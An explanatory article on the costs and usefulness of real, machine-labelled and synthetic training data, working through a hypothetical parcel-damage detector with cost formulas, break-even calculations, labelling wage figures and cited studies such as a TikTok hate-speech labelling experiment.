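# Real or synthetic training data: what each costs and when each is the right purchase

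## The choices: real, machine-labelled and synthetic data

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. Real data is recorded from the world, such as photographs, documents, sensor logs or people's answers to questions. In synthetic data, a program or a model generates the inputs. A synthetic example usually costs far less than a real one, but a model usually learns less from it, so the choice depends partly on how much the model learns for the money spent.

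### The parcel detector

A parcel depot might want a camera above its conveyor belt to pick out damaged parcels. Each photograph from the camera is an input. The answer attached to it, "damaged" or "intact", is its label, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the pair a labelled example. In training, a program runs batches of photographs through the model, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts it after each batch to bring the two closer. The depot then measures the trained model on a test set of photographs kept out of training.

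The test photographs have to be real, because the belt will carry real parcels. The fabric inspection project in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) had 195 of its own photographs from a production line and 1,000 images generated by Google's Gemini model, and it used the generated images only for training. Defects can be easier to detect in generated images than in real photographs, so including generated images in the test set could have made the score too high.

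Damage is also rare. In an undated account of its own damage detector, Amazon gives this as the reason training data is scarce. Suppose one parcel in a thousand is damaged (an invented figure). A detector that labels every parcel intact is then right 99.9% of the time but finds no damage. The depot would do better to state its required accuracy as two numbers: the share of damaged parcels the detector must catch, and the share of intact ones it may flag by mistake. Some kinds of damage are rarer still, such as a carton that got soaked and dried out again. A rare situation that the detector must still handle is called an edge case.

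Inputs and labels have separate costs. The belt camera photographs intact parcels all day for next to nothing, and the main expense is paying someone to look through the pictures. Anyone can label a crushed box at a glance, but the depot may wait a week for the next one. Detailed labels cost more. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, estimate that outlining objects in driving scenes takes 15 to 40 seconds per object, or 170 to 460 days of labelling time for 100,000 images. Some labels cannot be produced by annotators at all. A robot arm that picks strawberries needs the exact position and tilt of each fruit in space, and Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, note that nobody can get that by marking up photographs.

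### Five ways to get an example

Once input and label count as separate purchases, the depot has five options.

| Option | Input | Label | For the parcel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, human label | Recorded from the world | A person's judgement | Belt photographs that staff have sorted |
| Real, machine label | Recorded from the world | Another model's judgement | The same photographs, sorted by an existing vision model |
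| Rule-generated | Computed from formulas, logic or a simulator | Follows from the computation | Depth-sensor readings calculated for a dented box |
| Rendered | Image drawn from a 3D scene | Read off the scene description | A crushed 3D carton on a virtual belt |
| Model-generated | Text or image from a generative model | The prompt, or a later labelling step | Pictures made from the prompt "torn cardboard box on a conveyor" |

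Labels matter as much as inputs. When a program renders a scene with a dent in it, it places the dent itself and so has the exact outline. A generative model doesn't provide that outline. Sinha and colleagues describe a pipeline that added artificial defects to photographs of flawless surfaces and then needed a second model to locate them. This worked for compact pits but failed for thin, faint scratches.

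Actual projects combine these kinds of data. In *Parcel3D* (2023), Naumann, Hertlein and colleagues built a dataset close to what the depot needs. They took 209 box-shaped objects from a public library of scanned household goods, simulated such boxes falling onto a hard floor, and rendered more than 13,000 scenes with intact and crushed parcels. *Scrape, Cut, Paste and Learn* (2022) instead cuts parcels out of scraped pictures and pastes them onto other backgrounds, so the pixels are real but the arrangement is artificial. Real data can also come from outside the depot. *ARMBench* (2023) offers 19,303 images and 4,070 videos for detecting defects in robotic handling, but its packages came open or fell apart while a robot handled them, which differs from a belt crushing a corner.

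Definitions of synthetic data vary in the literature. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call any training signal synthetic if an automated pipeline produced it, which would include a real photograph with a machine label. It is useful for a buyer to distinguish such photographs from rendered images because their errors differ. A machine-labelled photograph of cardboard shows the material accurately but may have the wrong label, while a rendered image has the right label but may not look like real cardboard.

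### Where the information comes from

Synthetic data always depends on what somebody knew, measured or assumed about the world. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) classifies it by those assumptions. Simulated data can be reliable with little or no collected data if the assumptions are reliable, as with the rules of a game or the law of gravity. Unreliable assumptions can make the result very different from real behaviour, even if it started from collected data.

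The source of rule-generated data is the rule. The rules of chess are complete, so a program that follows them makes no mistakes about chess. Cardboard is harder to simulate, because Naumann and colleagues had to choose ranges for the height of the fall, the angle and the softness of the box, and they kept only boxes that retained between 75% and 90% of their volume. A detector trained on these simulated boxes learns those choices along with the physics of soft bodies.

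Rendered data depends on the objects and materials that people have built or scanned. The parcel scenes used 230 computer-made cardboard textures, plus logos and shipping labels from existing collections. As Sinha and colleagues stress, a renderer reproduces only the variation that someone put into the scene. If nobody modelled wet cardboard, the images won't show any. One hybrid dataset started from real images. To train a program that restores autochromes, an early kind of colour photograph whose green dye bleeds with age, researchers used a formula to simulate the bleeding on intact parts of real plates.

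With model-generated data the source is easy to overlook, because the generator seems to invent. It learned from real examples, and what it can pass on is limited by what it took in. Information theory has an exact statement of this, the data processing inequality. Let X be what the depot wants its detector to know about (how damaged parcels look), D the real data, and Z anything computed from D alone, whether a generator, its pictures or a detector trained on them. Then

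I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about parcels and cannot add any.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, measured the loss. They trained two models to tell aircraft types apart, one on 139,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion and the other on 139,000 real images found by searching LAION-2B, the huge public collection of captioned pictures that Stable Diffusion had learned from. Training on the generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while training on the real ones raised it to 82.7%. Buyers often have no access to a generator's training data, however, and generated images can then be worth paying for as an indirect way to use it.

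The case for synthetic data is weaker when the generator was trained only on the buyer's own data. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) splits the error of an estimate made from generated samples into two parts. Generating more samples reduces the part due to sampling, but not the part due to the generator's bias and the limited data it was trained on. For example, a generator trained on a depot's forty photographs of torn boxes can produce forty thousand variations, but these won't cover kinds of tear missing from the photographs. Augmentation can still give a steadier estimate from the same data.

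There is a way around the inequality, which is to bring in a signal from outside. Li and colleagues write S for that signal, and the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the last term is what S reveals about X beyond what D already contained. S might come from a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is right, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. It might equally be a depot worker who throws out generated parcels with impossible tears. Without such a signal things can go quietly wrong. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge other models' replies and then retrained it repeatedly on its own judgements. It accepted fewer replies each round, until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies themselves had not changed.

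*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds the qualification that mutual information ignores the work of computing. By that measure, the rules of chess already contain everything discovered by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game by playing against itself, but human players still learned from it. Computation can bring out what a rule only implies, so rule-generated data has a value that the inequality does not capture.

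### Domain gap and fidelity

A detector trained on synthetic parcels generally does worse on real ones than a detector trained on real parcels would. The difference between synthetic and real data that causes this is called the domain gap. Naumann and colleagues scored models out of 100 on how precisely they located parcels in a picture. Their own model scored 97.1 on synthetic intact parcels and 41.5 on photographs of real ones. A rival model trained on the same data dropped only from 93.2 to 82.1. The model with the higher synthetic score did much worse on real photographs, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the pictures, and a score on synthetic images is a poor guide to it.

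Those photographs showed only undamaged parcels. An automatic procedure had labelled them from depth-camera readings on the assumption that every parcel is a cuboid, which a crushed one is not. The researchers therefore had to assess the results for damaged parcels by looking at the output. They concluded that their simulated falls did not capture the variety of real dents, and they had not simulated water damage.

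Fidelity is the degree to which synthetic data matches real data in the respects that matter for the task, so the same synthetic image can be good enough for one task and not for another. A detector can learn the shape of a box from a crude render with flat lighting and plain brown sides, but it will not learn to recognise torn cardboard, because the render lacks the ragged edges and exposed fibres of a tear.

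How good a generated image looks is a poor guide to its value as training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the object's name, the newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures. Texture was part of the problem. Classifiers that saw only shapes lost relatively little accuracy from training on generated images, while those that saw only nine-by-nine-pixel patches lost considerably more. The newer generators also tended to produce a narrow range of attractive compositions. Detailed captions improved shape and variety but hardly improved texture, which is a problem for buyers who need images of materials such as torn cardboard.

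The same method of making synthetic data can work well for one job and poorly for another. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) made artificial defects by blending random blotches into pictures of undamaged surfaces. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a defective item gets a higher suspicion score than a sound one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). On the textures of a standard benchmark, artificial defects alone gave 0.995, against 0.994 with a tenth of the real defects. On reusable logistics containers, which pick up harmless wear and stains, artificial defects alone gave 0.70, against 0.88 with a tenth of the real defects.

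How training uses the defects also matters. Three other methods in the same experiments used artificial blotches as a contrast, to help the model learn more precisely what a normal container looks like. They reached 0.87 to 0.90 on the containers without using any real defects. Artificial defects used this way apparently only need to look different from an undamaged surface. This should be encouraging for a depot that has plenty of intact parcels and hardly any broken ones.

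### Why the price of one example misleads

Price lists for data give a price per image or per label, but the cost per usable example is higher when some of the data has to be rejected. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a project that needed pictures with and without bubbles for an automated laboratory generated 3,600 images for $68, or 1.9 cents each. Only 3,022 passed its quality checks, so each usable image cost 2.25 cents. The $68 also covers only the marginal cost of making images once the generator and the checks are in place. Setting those up is a fixed cost, which the buyer pays once regardless of how many images are made.

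A larger correction accounts for how much a model learns from each example. *UtilGen* (2025) compares about $800 for labelling 10,000 images by hand, a labelling vendor's figure, with $20 of computing to generate the same number, a ratio of forty to one. But the generated set that beat the real one in accuracy was five times as large and cost about $100, which reduces the ratio to eight to one. For the same reason, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic data for language models at equal budgets.

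The quantity to compare, then, is the cost of reaching a required accuracy on real inputs. Mahmood and colleagues give it a precise form. Let there be K sources of data, let q₁ to q_K be the numbers of examples bought from each, and c₁ to c_K their prices. If V(q₁, …, q_K) is the score of the trained model and V* the score it needs, the buyer should

minimise c₁q₁ + … + c_Kq_K, subject to V(q₁, …, q_K) ≥ V*.

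The buyer also pays any fixed cost of each source used. The formula doesn't require the purchased data to resemble the real world as closely as possible. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) makes this point about population surveys, where the sample most like the target can be the wrong one to buy when sources differ in price. To use the formula, the buyer must estimate V from small trial purchases, because nobody knows it in advance.

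Invented figures for the depot show how the ranking of the options can change. Suppose the detector must catch 95% of damaged parcels, and 5,000 real photographs of damage at $2 each would achieve this for $10,000. A rendering pipeline costs $4,000 to build and 2 cents an image to run. The depot spends $6,000 to build it and render 100,000 images, but the detector catches only 85% and has stopped improving. Rendered images have the lowest price per image, yet no number of them would meet the target. Suppose instead that the depot renders 50,000 images and adds 1,000 real photographs, for a total of $7,000, and the detector reaches 95%. This mixture has an effective sample size of 5,000, meaning that it trains the detector as well as 5,000 real photographs would, and it costs $3,000 less. If 1,500 real photographs had been enough, they would have cost $3,000, which is less than building the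 pipeline. The job would then have been below the break-even size, the point at which synthetic data starts to save money.

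## Adding up the cost of each kind of dataset

The parcel depot's prices of $2 per photograph and 2 cents per render were invented. To find an example's actual cost, a buyer has to add up everything that goes into it, including the money spent on examples that are discarded.

### The bill for real data

The first cost of real data is collection, which includes the camera, the person or vehicle carrying it, and the wait until something worth recording happens. The collector may then need to secure rights and consent. Publishers can charge for their text, and faces and number plates in street photographs may have to be blurred.

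Labelling is often the largest item. Its cost is the time one example takes, multiplied by the hourly wage and by the number of people who label it, because careful projects have two or three people label the same example and compare their answers. Somebody then reviews the labels, and some of the examples fail. The cost per usable real example is therefore

c_real = (a + g + k·t·w + v) / p,

where a is the cost of collection, g the cost of rights and consent, k the number of labellers, t the labelling time in hours, w the hourly wage, v the cost of review, and p the share of examples that pass.

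Discarding rejects before labelling them also lowers the cost. The formula as written includes the cost of labelling every reject. Suppose the depot's photographs cost 5 cents each to take and $1 each to label, and half of them are blurred (these figures are also invented). If the depot labels everything first, each usable photograph costs ($0.05 + $1) / 0.5, or $2.10. If a program removes the blurred ones before anyone labels them, the depot pays for two photographs but only one label per usable photograph, and the cost drops to $1.10.

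### A street image

Street scenes are a well-known example of slow labelling. In 2016, Cordts and colleagues released Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from a car driving through European cities, for research on self-driving. Annotators assigned nearly every pixel to a class such as road, pedestrian or sky, which took about 90 minutes per image, including quality control. The table uses that time in the formula, but every other input is invented.

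| Item | Assumption | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Car, driver and camera | $0.50 |
| Rights and consent | Blurring faces and number plates | $0.50 |
| Labelling and review | 1.5 hours × $12 × 1 person | $18.00 |
| Total before rejects | | $19.00 |
| Total per usable image | 95% pass | $20.00 |

Cityscapes has 5,000 images with labels this detailed, which at $20 each would cost $100,000. Nearly all of that would pay for labelling time. Having a second person label every image independently would raise the cost to almost $39 per image.

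Newer tools have cut the time a lot, although the published figures measure slightly different jobs. For *Segment Anything* (2023), Kirillov and colleagues had annotators click on an object and correct the outline a model proposed. The average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14 as the researchers retrained the model on the growing collection of outlines. Mahmood and colleagues give a similar estimate for driving scenes, 15 to 40 seconds per object.

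Suppose, for illustration, that a street scene has 60 things to outline. At 14 seconds each, they would take 14 minutes, about a sixth of the Cityscapes time, and the image would cost $4 instead of $20. The real saving is probably smaller, because the *Segment Anything* annotators didn't have to name what they outlined, whereas Cityscapes needs a class for every region. At $4 an image, collection and consent would make up a quarter of the bill, so a buyer who wants to save more would have to cut costs other than labelling.

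### What an hour of labelling costs

A wage of $12 is at the bottom of the current market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of a job board for this work, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. Typical rates ran from $35 to $150. At $50 an hour, the 90-minute street image costs $75. But the median includes rates for lawyers and mathematicians as well as for people who outline cars, so a buyer who only needs generalists can probably pay less.

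These are advertised rates, and workers' actual earnings may differ. An advert doesn't guarantee a full week of work, for instance, and a rate quoted as "up to" some figure may apply to few people. According to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), 54 of 350 open coding roles gave no rate, and the median for the rest was $60. The job board discloses on the same page that it may earn a commission when someone signs up through its links, so it has an interest in making the work look attractive.

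Expert work costs more, but rates vary very widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rate that each platform advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
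| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Part of the spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but it remains wide among roles open to US residents, where the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24. The categories are broad, so the higher-paying platform may be looking for surgeons and the lower-paying one for people with much less specialized skills. A buyer should therefore price the particular qualification the labels require, since "a medical expert" could cost $37 or $180 an hour.

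Individual listings offer even higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, mentions $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers.

At such rates even a quick label is expensive. If two doctors who each earn $180 an hour both spend five minutes on an X-ray, labeling that image costs $30 in wages. Asking them to pick the better of two chatbot answers would cost the same if it took as long.

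The buyer also pays the company that recruits the workers. Mercor hires professionals to produce training material for AI labs and grade models' answers, and its finances give an idea of the mark-up. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information, which had seen a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be some $410 million for the half-year.

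Each dollar of wages therefore costs the customer about $1.50. If the advertised wage is $50 an hour, w is $75 for a customer buying through such a company. With the same mark-up, the $20 street image would cost about $29.

The gap between what customers pay and what contractors earn may widen. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for next year and 56% for 2030. If contractors' pay made up all of its direct costs, customers would pay $1.85 per dollar of wages next year and $2.27 in 2030. Actual margins may be lower, because a company raising money has reason to forecast high margins and competition may push them down.

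Demand is growing quickly. Mercor's co-chief executive Brendan Foody said that the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this figure implies revenue of about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year.

### Rights to text

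The depot doesn't have to pay anyone for the rights to photographs of its own conveyor belt, but the rights to text can cost more than all the labelling. One public price comes from a lawsuit in which authors accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of using pirated copies of their books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91% of them.

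The court gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants, scheduled a first instalment of about 70% for the week of 23 November. On 28 November, Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that authors were receiving $2,203.56 per title. The rest depends on Anthropic's last payment of $450 million, which the company's stock market flotation in November made due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

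The $3,000 figure is an uncertain guide to the price of training data because the settlement compensates for how Anthropic acquired its copies. The judge who first handled the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic was wrong to get millions of them from pirate websites. By that reasoning, a developer who buys its books might owe little more than the cover price, although other courts could disagree, and a publisher selling access to an archive can charge whatever the buyer will pay.

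To use a price per title in the formula, the buyer has to divide it by the number of examples the title yields. If a book provides 300 passages (an invented figure), a price of $3,000 adds $10 to the cost of each passage. This is more than a worker on $50 an hour would earn in the ten minutes it might take to label a passage.

### The bill for synthetic data

Most of the spending on synthetic data may come before the first example exists. The fixed cost, F, covers 3D models, a simulator or renderer, writing and testing prompts, and above all the engineers who get everything to work together. Each example then adds a marginal cost, m. For a rendered image, this is computing time. For model-generated data, it is usually a fee per image or per token, the small unit of text by which providers bill.

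Some of the output will be useless. If checking one candidate costs s, and p is again the share that passes, then

c_syn = (m + s) / p,

and n usable examples cost F + n·c_syn altogether. A person's time can easily dominate s. A renderer may produce an image for less than a cent, but somebody on $12 an hour who looks at it for ten seconds adds more than three cents.

For the depot, an engineer might need 80 hours to build the pipeline. At $60 an hour, the median advertised rate for coding work, that comes to $4,800, and $200 for 3D cartons and textures brings the fixed cost F to $5,000. If a render costs 0.7 cents, an automatic check costs 0.1 cents, and 80% of the renders pass, then c_syn, the cost per usable image, is 1 cent. Apart from the hourly rate, these figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Engineering makes up 96% of the fixed cost, and the pipeline has to produce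 half a million usable images before the per-image costs add up to as much as the fixed cost.

A team can avoid the fixed cost by using a 3D world that somebody else has built. For *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter and colleagues captured street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's code was closed, so they could not read labels from a scene description. Instead, they intercepted the commands that the game sent to the graphics hardware and used them to identify patches of the picture with the same shape, texture and shading. When an annotator marked one patch as road, software gave the same label to matching patches in the other images.

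Labelling about 25,000 images this way took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds each. At the Cityscapes rate of 90 minutes per image, they would have taken 37,500 hours. At a wage of $12 an hour, the labelling would cost $588 instead of $450,000.

Much of that difference arose because the game's studio had already paid to create the streets, cars and weather. A buyer who can't use an existing game world, for technical reasons or because the licence forbids it, has to include in F the cost of making one.

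### Bubbles in a pipette

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* is useful for comparing costs because it used both real photographs and generated pictures. The generated pictures cost 2.25 cents each after accounting for rejects. The project's laboratory robot draws liquid into a pipette tip, and the researchers wanted to use a camera to detect air bubbles in the tip. Competent pipetting rarely produces bubbles, so they had to cause them deliberately.

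To collect real pictures, the robot held each tip up to a fixed camera in front of a black backdrop. A program discarded pictures in which the tip was blurred, hidden or out of frame. A simple classifier labelled most of the rest, and a person handled the fewer than 10% for which the classifier's confidence was low. The robot took a picture about every ten seconds. Attempts to photograph a tip without bubbles nearly always succeeded, but attempts to produce bubbles worked about 46% of the time, so each usable bubble picture took about 21 seconds. Over the whole campaign, the researchers took about 7,000 pictures and kept 3,202.

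The synthetic route used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model that edits pictures from written instructions, to alter real photographs of tips. The prompts asked it to change only the liquid's colour, its level and the number of bubbles, from none to fifteen, and to leave the tip, background and camera angle alone. The model made all 3,600 candidates in about half an hour. The classifier then checked whether each picture matched the label implied by its prompt, the quality program checked it as it would a photograph, and people looked at a small sample. This route yielded about 100 usable pictures a minute.

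The study reports that each real picture took 21 seconds to produce, but not how much money it cost. A generated picture cost 2.25 cents, so producing real pictures would have to cost $3.86 an hour to match it. The robot, its supplies and the person looking after it almost certainly cost more than that, so each additional picture of bubbles was cheaper to generate.

To find out how useful the cheaper pictures were, the researchers trained the same type of model on five mixtures of 2,240 pictures each and tested every version on 480 real photographs. The last column gives the number of mistakes, calculated from the reported accuracy.

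| Synthetic share of training set | Real pictures | Synthetic pictures | Accuracy | Mistakes in 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,240 | 0 | 99.58% | 2 |
| 25% | 1,680 | 560 | 99.58% | 2 |
| 50% | 1,120 | 1,120 | 99.38% | 3 |
| 75% | 560 | 1,680 | 99.17% | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 2,240 | 85.03% | about 72 |

Replacing three-quarters of the real pictures with generated ones added two mistakes, which could easily be chance, but replacing the last quarter added nearly seventy. The model trained only on generated pictures missed about 26 of the 255 tips with bubbles and raised false alarms on about 46 of the 225 clean tips. The model trained only on real pictures missed one tip with bubbles.

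The experiment can't establish that the 1,680 generated pictures were as useful as 1,680 real ones, because it lacks a run with only 560 real pictures. With a fixed camera, a black backdrop and one kind of object, 560 photographs might have been enough to reach 99% on their own, in which case the generated ones contributed almost nothing. Making the synthetic pictures also depended on real ones throughout, since the generator edited real photographs and a classifier chose which results to keep.

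The savings in money are modest as well. Suppose the real route costs $20 an hour (an invented figure), and half of the 1,680 replaced pictures would have shown bubbles. The real pictures would have cost about $145 and the generated ones cost $38, a saving of $107. That pays for less than two hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, and somebody had to write the prompts, batch scripts and checks. For a dataset this size, that fixed cost could easily exceed the saving.

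### The break-even size

The dataset size at which the fixed cost pays off depends on how many synthetic examples it takes to replace a real one. Let r be the number of real examples that one synthetic example replaces. If it takes ten renders to replace one photograph, r is 0.1.

A buyer who needs the equivalent of n real examples can buy them for n·c_real. The synthetic route needs n/r examples and costs F + n·c_syn/r. The two bills are equal when

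n·c_real = F + n·c_syn / r,

and solving for n gives the break-even size,

n* = F / (c_real − c_syn / r).

The denominator is the amount the buyer saves on each real example they no longer need, so n* is the number of those examples at which the total savings equal F.

The depot's pipeline has F = $5,000 and c_syn = $0.01. Suppose a photograph costs $0.10 to take, two people earning $20 an hour each spend a minute and a half marking the damage on it, and review costs $0.07. If 90% of the photographs pass review, c_real is ($0.10 + $1.00 + $0.07) / 0.9, or $1.30. The table shows the break-even size for different values of r.

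| r | Synthetic images to replace one real one | Their cost | Break-even size in real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.01 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $0.10 | about 4,200 |
| 0.02 | 50 | $0.50 | 6,250 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $1.00 | about 16,700 |
| 0.008 | 125 | $1.25 | 100,000 |
| 1/130 | 130 | $1.30 | none |

Making the synthetic images ten times less useful, from r = 1 to r = 0.1, raises the break-even size by less than a tenth, because the depot pays only a cent for each image. Further down the table, a similar drop in r raises it much more. Once r falls to c_syn/c_real, which is 1/130 here, the synthetic images needed to replace a photograph cost as much as the photograph. No dataset is then large enough to recover the fixed cost, and if r is lower still, every additional example increases the loss.

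Cheap labels also raise the break-even size. In *UtilGen*'s comparison, labelling an image by hand cost 8 cents and generating one cost 0.2 cents. A generated set five times as large beat the real one, so r was at least 0.2. If r is 0.2 and we assume, for illustration, a fixed cost of $5,000, the break-even size is about 71,000 images. Someone who needs 10,000 would save $700 on the images but spend $5,000 on the setup.

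Synthetic data pays for itself sooner when real labels are expensive. The X-ray that two doctors label for $30 costs $45 after a mark-up like Mercor's. If a $5,000 pipeline replaced each X-ray with ten synthetic images at a cent apiece, it would pay for itself after about 110 X-rays. But r could be close to zero, because a synthetic X-ray is only useful if the disease in it looks as it would in a patient, and getting this right may cost far more than $5,000.

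Better labelling tools can change which option is cheaper for the same dataset. Suppose a virtual city costs $200,000 to build and 10 cents per image to render, with r = 0.1 (all invented figures). If labelled street photographs cost $20 each, the city breaks even once it replaces about 10,500 of them. If new tools cut that price to $4, it must replace about 66,700. A buyer who compares today's rendering costs with the 90 minutes of labelling that each Cityscapes image needed in 2016 could build a city that never earns back its cost.

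F often needs two corrections. First, real data also has fixed costs, such as mounting the camera, writing instructions for the labellers and training them, so only the difference between the two fixed costs belongs in the formula. Second, a pipeline can serve more than one project. If the depot's owner has four similar depots that can all use the same renders, each depot's share of the $5,000 is a quarter, and its break-even size also falls to a quarter of what it was. Both routes require real photographs for the test set, so that cost cancels out.

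The formula's most serious weakness is that it assumes r is constant. r tends to fall as the synthetic set grows, because later images increasingly repeat what the model has already learned, while the renderer's errors in depicting cardboard appear in every image. Suppose the depot's first 10,000 renders improve the model as much as 1,000 photographs would, so that r is 0.1. Suppose also that 100,000 renders are equivalent to only 2,000 photographs, an average r of 0.02, and that further renders add nothing.

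A buyer who measured r on the first 10,000 renders would expect to break even at about 4,200 real examples, but the renders never replace more than 2,000. Those photographs would have cost $2,600, while the pipeline and its 100,000 images cost $6,000, so the synthetic route loses money at this depot at every size.

The decision changes if the pipeline already exists, because the $5,000 is already spent and the depot need only weigh the marginal cost of each further batch. The last 90,000 renders cost $900 and replace 1,000 photographs worth $1,300, so they are worth making. The depot should keep rendering as long as each new image replaces more than 1/130 of a photograph, and spend the rest of its budget on the camera and the people who sort its pictures.

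## Letting a model label real examples

The depot's belt camera already takes more photographs than anyone can look through. Before rejects, each real photograph cost the depot $1.17, of which $1.00 paid the two people who marked the damage. Having a vision model label the existing photographs might reduce that labeling cost, while rendering more inputs would not. If a machine label cost 1 cent (an invented figure) and were as good as the human one, a usable photograph would cost 20 cents instead of $1.30. At ten renders per photograph, the rendering pipeline would then break even at 50,000 photographs instead of about 4,200.

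### Hate speech on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested how good machine labels are on a task where inputs are free. The researchers downloaded German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties for training a small classifier to detect hostility towards immigrants. A language model narrowed 277,902 comments to a pool of 25,974 about immigration. Six crowdworkers, paid about $12 an hour, labelled 5,000 of these. For 1,200 of the 5,000, the researchers collected labels from three or six people and kept the majority label for evaluation. The other 3,800 got one label each and served as training data. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the whole pool from the same instructions.

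A human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about $0.001. The researchers trained four types of small language model on each set of labels. The table shows their macro-F1, a score out of 1 that is lowered by both missed hostility and false alarms, with equal weight for hostile and other comments.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
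| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

For the same number of labels, GPT-5.2's were about as useful for training as crowdworkers', and the larger machine-labelled set gave better results than the human-labelled one on three of the four models. The human labels were cheap ones, though. Two crowdworkers gave the same answer on only 80% of the evaluation comments, so a training set with one human answer per comment also contains many errors.

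The saving is also smaller than it looks from the prices. The $0.083 is an average per comment, and some comments had several answers. The six people gave about 8,150 answers for $416, or 5 cents each. Both routes need the human-labelled evaluation comments, which cost about $220 at 5 cents an answer. Including those, the human route costs $416 and the machine route about $250, a saving of 40%.

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made roughly two false alarms for every missed comment, about the same as those trained on human labels. With labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, the ratio was about three to one. Both sets of machine labels made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence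 cases would therefore miss more of the errors if its classifier was trained on machine labels.

The wording of the instructions also affected the labels. They asked whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. In a sample of 5,000 comments, people labelled 22.8% hostile and GPT-5.2 labelled 28.1% hostile. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 a single question instead, the 28.1% rose to 40.0%, apparently because it counted any negative comment that mentioned immigration. Asking two questions fixed this for most topics, but on border control GPT-5.2's rate was still 49 percentage points above the human rate.

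### Random and systematic errors

The border-control comments are an example of systematic error, in which a labeller gets the same kind of case wrong in the same direction. A buyer can overcome random errors, which follow no such pattern, by collecting more training data, but this doesn't work for systematic ones.

Suppose the depot's training set includes n photographs of cartons that got soaked and dried out again, and the detector learns whichever label most of them carry. If a labeller gets each photograph wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that most of the labels are wrong (for odd n) is

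P(n) = Σ C(n, j) · 0.2ʲ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j labels are wrong. This gives 20% for one photograph, 5.8% for five and 0.04% for twenty-five. Now suppose a second labeller takes every dried-out carton for an intact one and makes no other mistakes. All its labels for these cartons are wrong, whether there are five or five thousand. If dried-out cartons make up 2% of the photographs, the second labeller is 98% accurate and the first only 80%, yet only the first can teach the detector about water damage.

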